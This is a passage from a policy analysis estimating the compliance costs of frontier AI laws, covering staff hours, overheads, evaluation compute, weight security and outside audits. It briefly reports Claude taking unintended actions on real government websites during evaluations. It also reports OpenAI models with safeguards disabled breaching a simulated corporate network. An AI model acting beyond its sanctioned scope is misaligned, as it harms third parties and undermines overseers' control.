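Industry groups said the estimate was too low. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for reports to be due once or twice a year. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, objected to the burden of reporting every quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and concluded that the bureau had understated the work. It said the work would require contributions from the staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them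 and forecast customers' demand for computing, and from the lawyers who support them.

The objection is plausible. At 333 hours a year, the five groups on the Chamber's list would share about 83 hours a quarter, or about 17 hours each. Each group would have about two working days to gather its information, write it up, check it and answer follow-up questions. That seems short for a team that has to summarise its red-team results for a national security agency.

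But the proposal also had features that would have saved time. Companies that had completed a mandatory survey in January 2024 would have had to report only what had changed since then, and a company with no changes could have said so in a simple notification. None of the three groups gave its own figure, and all had a reason to make the burden sound heavy. Rinehart quotes one outside estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, from the chief executive of a business that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She had no obvious knowledge of frontier AI development. At $233 an hour, that is about 2,450 to 3,500 hours a year. Rinehart also asked three language models, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

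Similar estimates have erred in both directions, so they don't settle the question. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which examined 200 official estimates of paperwork burdens. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

For a large developer, though, these sums are small. At $233 an hour, 333 hours cost about $78,000. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, about $776,000, it would be less than 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under the state laws.

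The rule never took effect, so no company filed a report under it and nobody can check the estimate against experience. The bureau did not issue a final version, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's basis, President Biden's October 2023 executive order, as "now-repealed". Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has since drawn up its own framework for AI models but had not published it by mid-October 2026. Without the text, outsiders cannot estimate how many hours its duties would take.

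The figure still has some use as a benchmark for California's summaries of risks from internal use, which are normally quarterly. These resemble the federal reports but don't cover weight ownership or planned training runs, and the developer only has to summarise assessments it has already made. If 83 hours a quarter was a fair estimate for the federal reports, California's summaries should take less time.

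### Measuring compliance work from job descriptions

Another approach is to start with what companies already pay staff to do regulatory work. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang (2023) estimated that this work accounted for 1.34% of an average American firm's total labour costs between 2002 and 2014.

Their method has four steps:

1. They took 19,636 one-sentence descriptions of tasks from O*NET, a database that describes what people in each American occupation do. They searched these for words such as "regulation", "statute" and "compliance", then removed false matches by hand, such as tasks where "code" meant computer code. This left 829 tasks.
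2. They scored each task from 0 to 1. A task that mentioned regulation directly started at 1, and one that matched only a looser word, such as "license", started at 0.75. If a description covered several topics, they reduced the score. A task with six topics, only one of them regulation, kept a sixth of its score.
3. They averaged the scores for each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks. Compliance officers came out highest, at 34.3%.
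4. They applied these percentages to the wages that about 1.2 million workplaces reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

In a hypothetical firm of 100 people who all earn the same, two are compliance officers, an occupation that scores 34.3%, and the other 98 are in occupations that score 1%. Regulatory work then accounts for (2 × 34.3% + 98 × 1%) ÷ 100, or about 1.67% of the wage bill. An estimate that counted only the compliance department would miss more than half of this, because it comes from people in other jobs.

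Trebbi and Zhang tested the measure against known changes in the law. After Congress restricted credit card fees in 2009, the share of wages spent on regulatory work rose sharply at card issuers and stayed roughly flat at other non-bank lenders.

The 1.34% figure depends on cautious definitions. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), a later version of the paper, also uses a broader measure that includes tax compliance, which gives 3.33%. Total hours under the narrow measure came to 49% of the hours federal agencies had predicted, and under the broad measure to 121%. Both measures also include work for state and local rules, which the federal predictions do not, so agencies do not seem to have understated compliance hours by much on average, and may have overstated them. This is evidence against the idea that official estimates are always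 far too low, though an average is little guide to any single rule.

The study has several limits:

- It leaves out payments to outside lawyers, accountants and other advisers. Surveys cited in the paper put these at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but the share could be much larger for an AI developer that must hire evaluators and auditors.
- The 1.34% figure leaves out equipment. Trebbi and colleagues found that including equipment and tools raised the total by about 20%.
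- It does not separately measure the one-off cost of learning a rule and setting up systems to comply.
- It gives everyone in an occupation the same score. A software developer who tests models for help with bioweapons counts the same as one who designs games.

The last of these matters most for frontier AI. O*NET's descriptions of computing jobs are unlikely to include the tests that the EU Code requires, so the method would probably miss most of the substantive work. It would capture more of the work of lawyers and policy staff. The data also end in 2014, long before any frontier AI law.

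Even so, 1.34% is useful for checking whether an estimate is plausible. A developer with 3,000 staff on $400,000 a year has a wage bill of $1.2 billion. At the average rate, it would spend about $16 million a year on staff time for all regulation, from workplace safety to data protection. If someone claims that frontier AI laws alone cost this developer $50 million a year in staff time, that is about three times what an average firm with the same wage bill spends on all regulation. This is possible, since Trebbi and Zhang found a few firms above 10%, but the claim would need good evidence.

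The share of wages spent on compliance also varies somewhat with firm size. In the final version of their paper, published in *The Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang reported that the share is highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 18% higher than at the largest firms. A developer with several thousand staff is well above that size.

### Two ways to count overheads

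Staff who work on compliance also need desks, computers and managers. The OECD notes that companies disagree about what counts as an overhead, which makes their survey answers hard to compare, so it often prefers a standard percentage. It gives the example of a manual from Victoria that sets overheads at 50% of direct wages.

New Zealand's manual is stricter and counts overheads only if the rule increases them. In its example, a company of 100 people that adds two more is unlikely to spend more on overheads, but one that adds 50 probably will.

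The table shows the results of both approaches for a developer with 3,000 staff. The costs for the largest team include an assumed $50,000 per person for new offices and managers.

| Added compliance team | Wages | Overheads at 50% of wages | Only added overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people on $100,000 | $1 million | $500,000 | About zero |
| 10 people on $400,000 | $4 million | $2 million | About zero |
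| 300 people on $400,000 | $120 million | $60 million | $15 million |

For ten well-paid staff, the two methods differ by about $2 million a year. Much of the gap comes from applying a percentage meant for ordinary wages to very high ones. The 50% rule gives an engineer on $400,000 four times the overheads of a colleague on $100,000, even though she doesn't need a desk that costs four times as much. Counting share awards as wages would raise the figure further.

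New Zealand's approach fits the concept of incremental cost better and is the better starting point for a frontier developer. But it can miss real costs when several laws take effect together. Suppose the EU Code and three state laws each lead a developer to hire 20 people. An official looking at any one law might reasonably decide that 20 more people make no difference to a company of 3,000. But the four laws together have added 80 people, and the developer may have had to rent another floor for them.

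### Quality systems, reporting channels and board briefings

Some duties require a company to maintain a process, and much of the cost of complying with them is in management and support. The best-known example in AI law is the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires of providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It must include written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and accountability. The duty does not apply to general-purpose models as such, but a frontier developer's safety framework is a similar system.

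Research for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the Act estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Five years of maintenance would therefore cost about €357,000, more than the highest set-up estimate. Annual maintenance is 22% to 37% of the set-up cost, fairly close to the 15% to 30% that California assumed for its privacy rules.

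These figures are for a company that starts with no system and pays ordinary wages. If a frontier developer needed the same hours at three times the wage, and the whole cost were labour, it would spend about €580,000 to €990,000 to set up the system. A developer that already had a safety framework would spend far less.

California's anonymous reporting channel for employees, with its monthly updates, is a smaller duty. Suppose twelve employees each report a concern in a year and each case stays open for three months. The developer would write 36 updates, which might take an hour each. Investigating the concerns at 40 hours a case would take another 480 hours, bringing the total cost to about $120,000 at $233 an hour. Many large companies already have a hotline and would investigate serious concerns without a law, so the updates may account for most of the cost the law adds.

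The developer must also share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If staff spend 30 hours preparing each briefing, the four briefings cost about $28,000 a year. The OECD treats management time as an overhead, so an official who has already added 50% for overheads would count the directors' time twice by also adding an hour for each director. Under New Zealand's rule, the directors' time counts as a cost only if the company pays them more or appoints new directors.

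### Whether AI will do the work

All these estimates assume that people do the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this will be less and less true. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are building agents that can carry out a growing range of tasks on a computer.
2. Much of the work that AI safety laws require is done on a computer.
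3. AI agents will therefore be able to do much of it, and probably more cheaply than staff.
4. So forecasts based on staff hours will overstate the cost of complying in future.

The paper's two authors say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI. Their examples include running standard safety tests, having one model look for flaws in another, filing transparency reports, following changes in the law and writing to regulators. They also describe exceptions:

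- **Physical tasks.** An AI agent cannot guard a data centre.
- **Tasks that require people.** In some red-team tests, people have to come up with the attacks themselves.
- **Fixed waiting periods.** If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation does not shorten the wait.

One proposal is for some laws to take effect only once compliance is cheap. For example, a law on exporting dangerous models would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated tool can identify the models the law covers. The tool would have to cost at most $10,000 per evaluation and have error rates of at most 1%. Its proponents accept that such a trigger could come too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tool does. The frontier AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have no such trigger. They start on fixed dates, so developers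 have to comply whatever the cost at the time.

Automation might reduce the staff time needed for the transparency report. Collecting results, drafting and publishing take 220 of the 300 hours, and legal and security review takes the other 80. If AI cut the 220 hours by 90%, to 22, the total would fall to 102 hours, a saving of about two-thirds. But lawyers may want to check a machine's draft more carefully than a colleague's, because California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If review time doubled to 160 hours, the total would be 182 hours and the saving would fall to 39%.

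There is some evidence that this has begun. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that some frontier developers already use automated red-teaming in their safety work, and that compliance professionals report significant benefits from AI tools. It treats claims from companies that sell compliance software with more scepticism, since they have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic. No frontier developer appears to have published how many hours its compliance work took before and after it brought in AI. A developer that already uses AI to write its system cards also has a lower base-case cost, so automation reduces both the cost under the law and the base-case cost subtracted from it.

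Some of the newer duties are harder to automate because they require someone outside the company. A developer cannot replace the EU Code's independent evaluators or the Illinois auditor with its own model. The evaluators and auditors can use AI themselves, but whether they pass the savings on to developers depends on how much competition they face.

Automated testing may save staff time, but it can also create work. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during evaluations and internal use, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's staff had to investigate these actions, report them and suspend live internet access for the company's internal evaluations.

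## Computing, security equipment and other inputs

Developers also need chips, software and secure buildings to test and protect their models. Some of these count as equipment costs (capital goods and software), and others as materials costs (inputs that the firm changes or uses up).

The OECD notes that equipment often makes up a very large part of compliance costs. The most important input for an AI developer is computing power, which can belong in either category.

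### Turning a purchase into an annual cost

A developer pays for equipment once but uses it for several years. To compare the purchase with wages, an official can convert it into equal annual payments. The OECD reproduces a formula for this from British government guidance:

**Annual cost = present value ÷ a**

**a = ((1 + r) / r) × (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^t)**

The present value is the sum of all costs over the period, with later payments discounted. The discount rate is r, and t is the number of years. Suppose a developer buys security hardware for $10 million, expects it to last four years and uses a rate of 7%:

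- a = (1.07 / 0.07) × (1 − 1 / 1.07^4) ≈ 3.62
- Annual cost = $10 million ÷ 3.62 ≈ $2.76 million

The formula assumes each payment is made at the start of the year. The four payments add up to about $11 million, and the extra $1 million is the cost of tying up the capital. An official who sets r at the firm's own cost of capital has therefore already counted the financial cost and should not add it again.

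The annual cost depends heavily on the equipment's economic life, which can end while the equipment still works. The same $10 million comes to about $5.17 million a year over two years, but $1.96 million over six. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, points out that AI hardware loses value quickly because faster and more efficient chips replace it. Assuming too long a life would therefore understate the annual cost of chips.

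### Three ways to record the same computing

An official could record the computing power for a single evaluation in three ways:

- **Materials.** If the developer rents chips from a cloud company, the test uses up computing time much as it uses up electricity.
- **Equipment.** If the developer buys chips for testing, they are capital goods.
- **Opportunity cost.** If the developer takes chips it already owns away from training, it loses whatever the training would have earned.

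Rented computing fits better under materials than under external services, even though the developer pays an outside supplier for it. The OECD uses the external services category for suppliers who help a firm to comply, such as consulting engineers, while a cloud company rents out the same chips for any purpose.

Suppose an evaluation takes 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The table uses a rental price of $2.50 an hour, the figure assumed in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other prices are illustrative.

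| Category | How the official values the 10,000 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Rent, at $2.50 an hour | $25,000 |
| Equipment | A share of the purchase price, at $1.26 an hour | $12,600 |
| Opportunity cost | Lost return from training, at $4 an hour | $40,000 |

The equipment figure is based on a chip that costs $40,000, including its share of the server, and runs constantly for four years. The annual-cost formula gives about $11,000 a year per chip, or $1.26 an hour before electricity. If the chip stood idle half the time, the cost per hour of use would double to $2.52.

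Adding all three figures, for a total of $77,600, would count the same hours three times. The cost depends on what the developer did because of the law. If it rented 6,000 hours and diverted the other 4,000 from training, the cost would be $15,000 in materials plus $16,000 in opportunity cost, or $31,000 in total.

### What evaluations cost to run

Much of the public evidence on running costs comes from agent benchmarks. These give a model a set of tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and let it work through each one in many steps. Most measure ordinary skills, but tests for dangerous capabilities often work similarly.

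The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares models on nine such benchmarks. Hugging Face puts the cost of running nine models through them at about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. The typical cost is lower, because a few expensive runs raise the average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that testing one agent (a model together with the software that lets it use tools) on a selection of these benchmarks cost a median of about $800.

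The table gives the cost of running several benchmarks once. The figures come from Ndzomga, Hugging Face and *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how well agents forecast world events.

| Benchmark | What one pass covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 software faults | Median $163, maximum $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 tasks for a general assistant | Median $140, maximum $2,829 |
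| FutureSim | One long forecasting simulation | About $50 to $150 for two models, plus up to $50 for grading |
| RE-Bench | Seven AI research tasks of up to eight hours | $140 to $840 for chips |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The price of the model explains much of the variation in testing costs. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 business tasks, Claude Opus 5 cost $191 to test and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $16, though Gemini scored slightly higher. How the tester pays also affects the cost. The *FutureSim* researchers ran two expensive models through subscriptions costing roughly $220 a month each. They thought paying for each token, the unit of text by which companies usually charge, might have cost ten times as much.

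A developer testing its own model pays neither price. It pays for the chips and electricity but not the seller's profit margin, so published figures may overstate what a single run costs the developer.

But developers usually need more than one run to get a reliable result, because agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face calculates that eight repeats would raise the cost of the nine-model comparison to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Developers also test unfinished versions during training. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of a costly software benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model and notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of runs.

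Testers can save money by using fewer tasks, but the smaller tests may not be suitable for legal compliance. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The remaining tasks ranked agents in nearly the same order but predicted their actual scores much less reliably. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the score, because a model can rank below its competitors and still be dangerous. *EarlyEval*, which stops a run once the outcome looks predictable, may be more useful here because its estimates of success rates stayed close to those from full runs.

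### What a $168 cyber test leaves out

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the network in every completed run.

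Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. If its 12 runs cost an average of $168 each, they cost about $2,000 in total.

These figures cover only the use of the model. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Staff at AISI also prepared the runs and interpreted the results. If five specialists costing $250,000 a year each had worked full time for the five months, building the network would have cost about $520,000, roughly 3,100 times the cost of the median run.

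A developer that built such a network to comply with a law could treat it as equipment and spread the cost over its useful life. At 7%, $520,000 over four years comes to about $144,000 a year. But a test is no longer useful for comparing new models' capabilities once they all pass it, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. If a developer had to build a new network every year, the annual cost would be the full $520,000.

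Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that accurate security benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive to build as larger tests used more computing power. That may be true for a small research group, but $520,000 a year is at most about 0.1% of revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Some evaluations also need people. RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts, who made 71 attempts at its tasks. Each attempt took up to eight hours, so the experts worked at most 568 hours, which would cost up to $56,800 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour. One pass by an AI agent uses at most $840 of chip time.

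A study of whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack could cost more. The developer might compare a group that has the model with one that does not. Paying 100 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $200,000, which would count as labour or external services, depending on who employs them. The fees of outside evaluators would be extra.

### What it costs to protect model weights

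Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The EU Code sets a minimum standard for protecting weights against insiders and non-state outsiders, while the American state laws set no minimum.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common scale of five security levels. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, so it is roughly what the EU Code requires. SL5 is far more demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

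In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much further behind. If so, many developers were already partway to the level that the Code requires. The estimate was informal, and developers may have improved their security since then.

The most prominent cost figure comes from IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, which wrote that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". Most of that could be the ordinary cost of a data centre. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $35 billion to $60 billion. For example, if an ordinary centre cost $45 billion and a secure one $50 billion, security would account for $5 billion of the total.

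None of the laws in force in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires SL5, so that $5 billion would not be a cost of complying with them. The cost of moving from SL2 to SL3 is more relevant, but there appears to be no public estimate of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closing the security gaps at AI companies would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and facilities. Protecting supply chains and buildings would probably also take years.

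Security measures may cost developers more in lost staff time than in equipment. Thiergart warned that dividing information among staff as strictly as some secret government programmes do would make AI companies much less productive. If milder restrictions slowed work by 2% at a developer with a $1.2 billion wage bill, the lost staff time would be worth $24 million a year, almost nine times the annual cost of the $10 million in security hardware.

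### Gross and net equipment costs

Equipment a firm buys to comply with a law can also be useful to its business, and the firm might have bought some of it anyway. The OECD advises officials to report both the gross cost, which is the full price of purchases prompted by the law, and the net cost, which is the part they can fairly attribute to the law.

Sometimes a law only brings a purchase forward. Suppose a developer planned to buy the $10 million of security hardware in two years and replace it every four years after that. If a law makes it buy the hardware now, the gross cost is $10 million. Each later replacement also comes two years earlier, so the law adds only two years of use. At $2.76 million a year, the net cost is about $5.3 million in present value.

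The gross cost still matters because the developer has to pay the whole $10 million up front. The OECD notes that this can be a serious problem when firms have trouble raising money, even if the net cost is low.

### Weight security as a test of net cost

Developers have strong business reasons to protect their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND researchers warn that leaks of the ideas behind new training methods could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. A law requiring security may therefore seem to have almost no net cost.

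IFP agrees that companies want to protect their intellectual property, but argues that they will still spend too little on security. In its view, a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and is at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security and its competitors do not.

To see how this affects net cost, suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $300 million and everyone else $2 billion. Without protection, the chance of theft is 4% a year.

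| Security measure | Annual cost | Chance of theft | Expected annual saving to developer | Expected annual saving to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic protection | $5 million | Falls from 4% to 2% | $6 million | $40 million |
| Further protection | $10 million | Falls from 2% to 1% | $3 million | $20 million |

The developer would pay for basic protection without a law, because it saves more than it costs. It would not pay for further protection, even though the total benefit to everyone is $23 million. If a law led a developer with no protection to buy both, the gross cost would be $15 million a year and the net cost $10 million.

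An official could also subtract the $3 million that the extra protection saves the developer, leaving $7 million. The OECD says a net figure should allow for benefits to the business, but doesn't specify how large the discount should be. Reporting the $10 million cost and the $3 million benefit separately would be clearer, especially since the benefit depends on a guess about the chance of theft.

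The net cost of California's security provisions is probably small, because each developer chooses its own protections and describes them. The EU Code may have a higher net cost for a developer that would otherwise have stopped at SL2. If AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper, as AISI's results suggest, developers will have more reason to buy strong security even without a legal requirement. Their total security spending could then rise while the part attributable to the law falls.

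### Whether safety work can be separated from development

Deciding how much computing power counts towards a law's threshold raises a similar problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers should count almost all the computing power they use to develop a model, but exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. Examples of such work include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. Without the exclusion, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to do less safety work.

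The exclusion applies only if the work does not also make the model more capable. Many safety activities would have trouble meeting that condition. For example, a test of whether a model can break into computer networks also shows how well it could find security flaws for paying customers. If the developer uses the results to decide how to retrain the model, the test becomes part of ordinary development. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that safety and capability work cannot be cleanly separated, and that companies may present capability research as safety work. They would require developers to justify each exclusion in an auditable, itemised report.

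Even a perfect list of exclusions would not give the cost of a law, because it would sort activities by their purpose, not by whether the developer would have done them anyway. A company might test for bioweapons risks purely to protect the public and have done so for years before any law required it. Those tests would qualify for the exclusion but add nothing to the law's cost. Another company might run extra cyber tests only because of a law, which would add to the law's cost, but the tests might not qualify if the company then used the results to improve its product.

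The itemised reports could still help an official estimate costs. Suppose a report showed that a developer used 10,000 chip-hours on evaluations, 6,000 to compare its model with competing products and 4,000 to test for dangerous capabilities. If the developer would have spent 3,000 hours on the dangerous-capability tests without the law, the law added 1,000 hours. At $2.50 an hour, the incremental cost would be $2,500, compared with $25,000 for all the evaluations. The official could take the 4,000 hours from the report but would have to estimate the 3,000.

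## Payments to evaluators, auditors, lawyers and regulators

Developers pay outsiders for some compliance work, such as testing a model or reviewing a legal filing. The OECD counts these payments as an external services cost. If a salaried lawyer or tester does the same work, the cost is direct labour.

Firms usually find external services the easiest cost to report. The OECD explains that many have outsourced technical work before, so they know the market price and can judge how big a job is. The payment also appears as a separate item in their accounts.

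An invoice doesn't include the time the developer's own staff spend on the work. If an auditor charges $300,000 and the developer's staff spend 400 hours finding records and answering questions, their time adds about $93,000 at $233 an hour. The invoice also doesn't show whether the developer would have bought the service without the law.

According to the OECD, firms tend to hire outsiders when they lack technical expertise or have too little notice of a rule for their own staff to cope. Frontier developers have plenty of expertise in their own models, and hire outsiders mainly because some rules call for a judgement from someone independent.

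### Testing, auditing and legal advice

An evaluator might test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether managers looked at the results before release. A lawyer advises on whether the promised tests satisfy the law. A developer can pass an audit even if an evaluator finds that its model is dangerous, because the developer may have followed its own rules for handling such a model.

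The table shows how the laws treat testing and auditing by outsiders.

| Law | Outside tests of models | Outside audits of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Code of Practice expects them, except for models that are "similarly safe or safer" | Not required for general-purpose models |
| California | The developer describes its own approach | In earlier versions of SB 53, then removed |
| New York | The developer describes its own approach | In an earlier draft, then removed |
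| Illinois | The developer describes its own approach | Required every year from 2028 |

The EU Code asks developers to include any results from outside evaluators in their report on each model, or explain why there are none. *AI Audits* notes that the Code also recommends regular security reviews by outsiders and "bug bounties", which are rewards for people who find security flaws. The AI Act itself requires outside audits only for some high-risk systems.

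Outside testing is optional under California's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a developer that hires no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September, and the committee lists the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

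New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act. *AI Audits* reports that an early draft required an annual audit, a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. Illinois later enacted all three. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The law firm compares the Illinois audits to those required by the EU's Digital Services Act.

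None of the laws requires a developer to hire an outside lawyer, but a developer has reasons to hire one under all of them. Law firms such as Cooley and Latham & Watkins publish free summaries that help developers find out what their duties are under new laws, but a developer may still want paid advice on whether its own framework meets those duties. Much of the spending on this advice is a one-off cost of learning the rules, so an official should record it under either implementation costs or external services, but not both.

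### A proposal for wider audits

The Illinois audit is narrow compared with what some specialists want. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that independent experts should check developers' claims about safety and security, using confidential information. Their audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model damaging property because it pursued the wrong goal
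- theft of models or user data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

For each risk, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. By contrast, the Illinois auditor checks compliance with one section of a law that covers only catastrophic risk.

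The proposal would also cover a different set of companies. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best. Their proposal would cover a company that built such a system with little computing power, but the state laws would not.

Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the developer allocates computing power, and governance records such as minutes. They would also interview staff. To protect secrets, a developer could show some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

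The proposal has four levels of assurance, which describe how confident outsiders can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mostly about a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
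| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Each higher level of audit would probably cost more, because the auditor has to check things it would otherwise have taken on trust. At a low level, the auditor might accept a summary of test results. At a higher level, it might ask for the original records, question the staff who ran the tests and repeat some of the tests.

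The length of an audit is also hard to set in advance. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They want periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. A developer that released four models in a year might therefore pay for one main audit, four smaller reviews and continuous monitoring.

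Few organisations could staff such an audit alone, so the proposal allows subcontractors and consortia. *AI Audits* suggests a similar team for state audits, led by a large accounting firm, with a specialist in testing frontier models and, where needed, a security company. This would bring in the right skills, but the developer would have to pay for the time the firms spend coordinating.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI or might sell audits, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They have relevant experience but may also gain from wide and frequent audits, so some caution is reasonable. The case for checking confidential records doesn't depend on their interests, though, because an outsider cannot verify from public documents that a company ran a test properly.

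### What outside work might cost

Actual prices are hard to find. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually give outsiders confidential access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. *AI Audits* discusses cost as a drawback of audits but gives no price.

An official could estimate these payments by multiplying the number of people by the days they work and their daily rate. In the table below, the 20 days for testing match the minimum access period that the EU Code recommends for outside evaluators. The other numbers are illustrative.

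| Service | People | Days each | Daily rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of one model | 4 | 20 | $2,500 | $200,000 |
| Illinois audit | 5 | 30 | $2,500 | $375,000 |
| Company-wide audit at AAL-2 | 12 | 60 | $2,500 | $1.8 million |
| Legal advice on a new state law | 2 | 5 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

An audit's price depends most on the size of the audit team, which depends on how the auditor interprets the law. Illinois requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. One auditor might interview five managers and read the company's policies, while another might trace every safety decision over the past year. Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards developed mainly for company accounts, so they may not make clear how much checking is enough for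 an AI developer.

Even the company-wide audit would cost less than 0.4% of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold. If the true price were five times higher, at $9 million, the audit would still cost less than 2% of revenue. That would be a large expense for a developer of that size but a small one for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

The incremental cost may be even lower. If a developer releases four models a year and already pays outsiders to test three of them, a rule requiring tests of all four adds $200,000 for the fourth test, not $800,000.

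### Sudden demand for a few suppliers

Officials should normally estimate costs from current market prices. That estimate can be too low if a law greatly increases demand and suppliers cannot expand quickly, because buyers will bid the price up. The OECD discusses this problem under materials costs, but the reasoning applies equally to services.

Because future prices are so uncertain, the OECD would adjust them only if the item makes up a large part of the total cost, there is a strong logical argument that prices will change, or there is evidence of such a change in places that already have a similar rule. AI audits meet the first two conditions, since the audit is the main new expense in the Illinois act and *AI Audits* describes a scarcity of people who understand both corporate auditing and the safety of frontier models. There is no experience from other states yet to show whether audits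 meet the third.

Demand for specialists who can do the Illinois audits may rise before those audits begin. Developers could also need them to meet the White House's December 2026 deadline for hiring safety auditors and to carry out the outside evaluations in the EU Code.

Large accounting firms could enter the market fairly easily, since Illinois lets an auditor contract with experts instead of employing them. That would add audit firms but not experts. Governments and developers are competing for the same experts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists one writer who has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another who has joined Anthropic.

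Rules on independence also reduce the supply of evaluators and auditors. *AI Audits* advises that an evaluator who designs a developer's most important tests should not later grade them. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before people can move between developers and auditors. Both measures would make audits more credible but would exclude some of the best-qualified people for a time. Illinois bars an auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, but does not define "financial interest".

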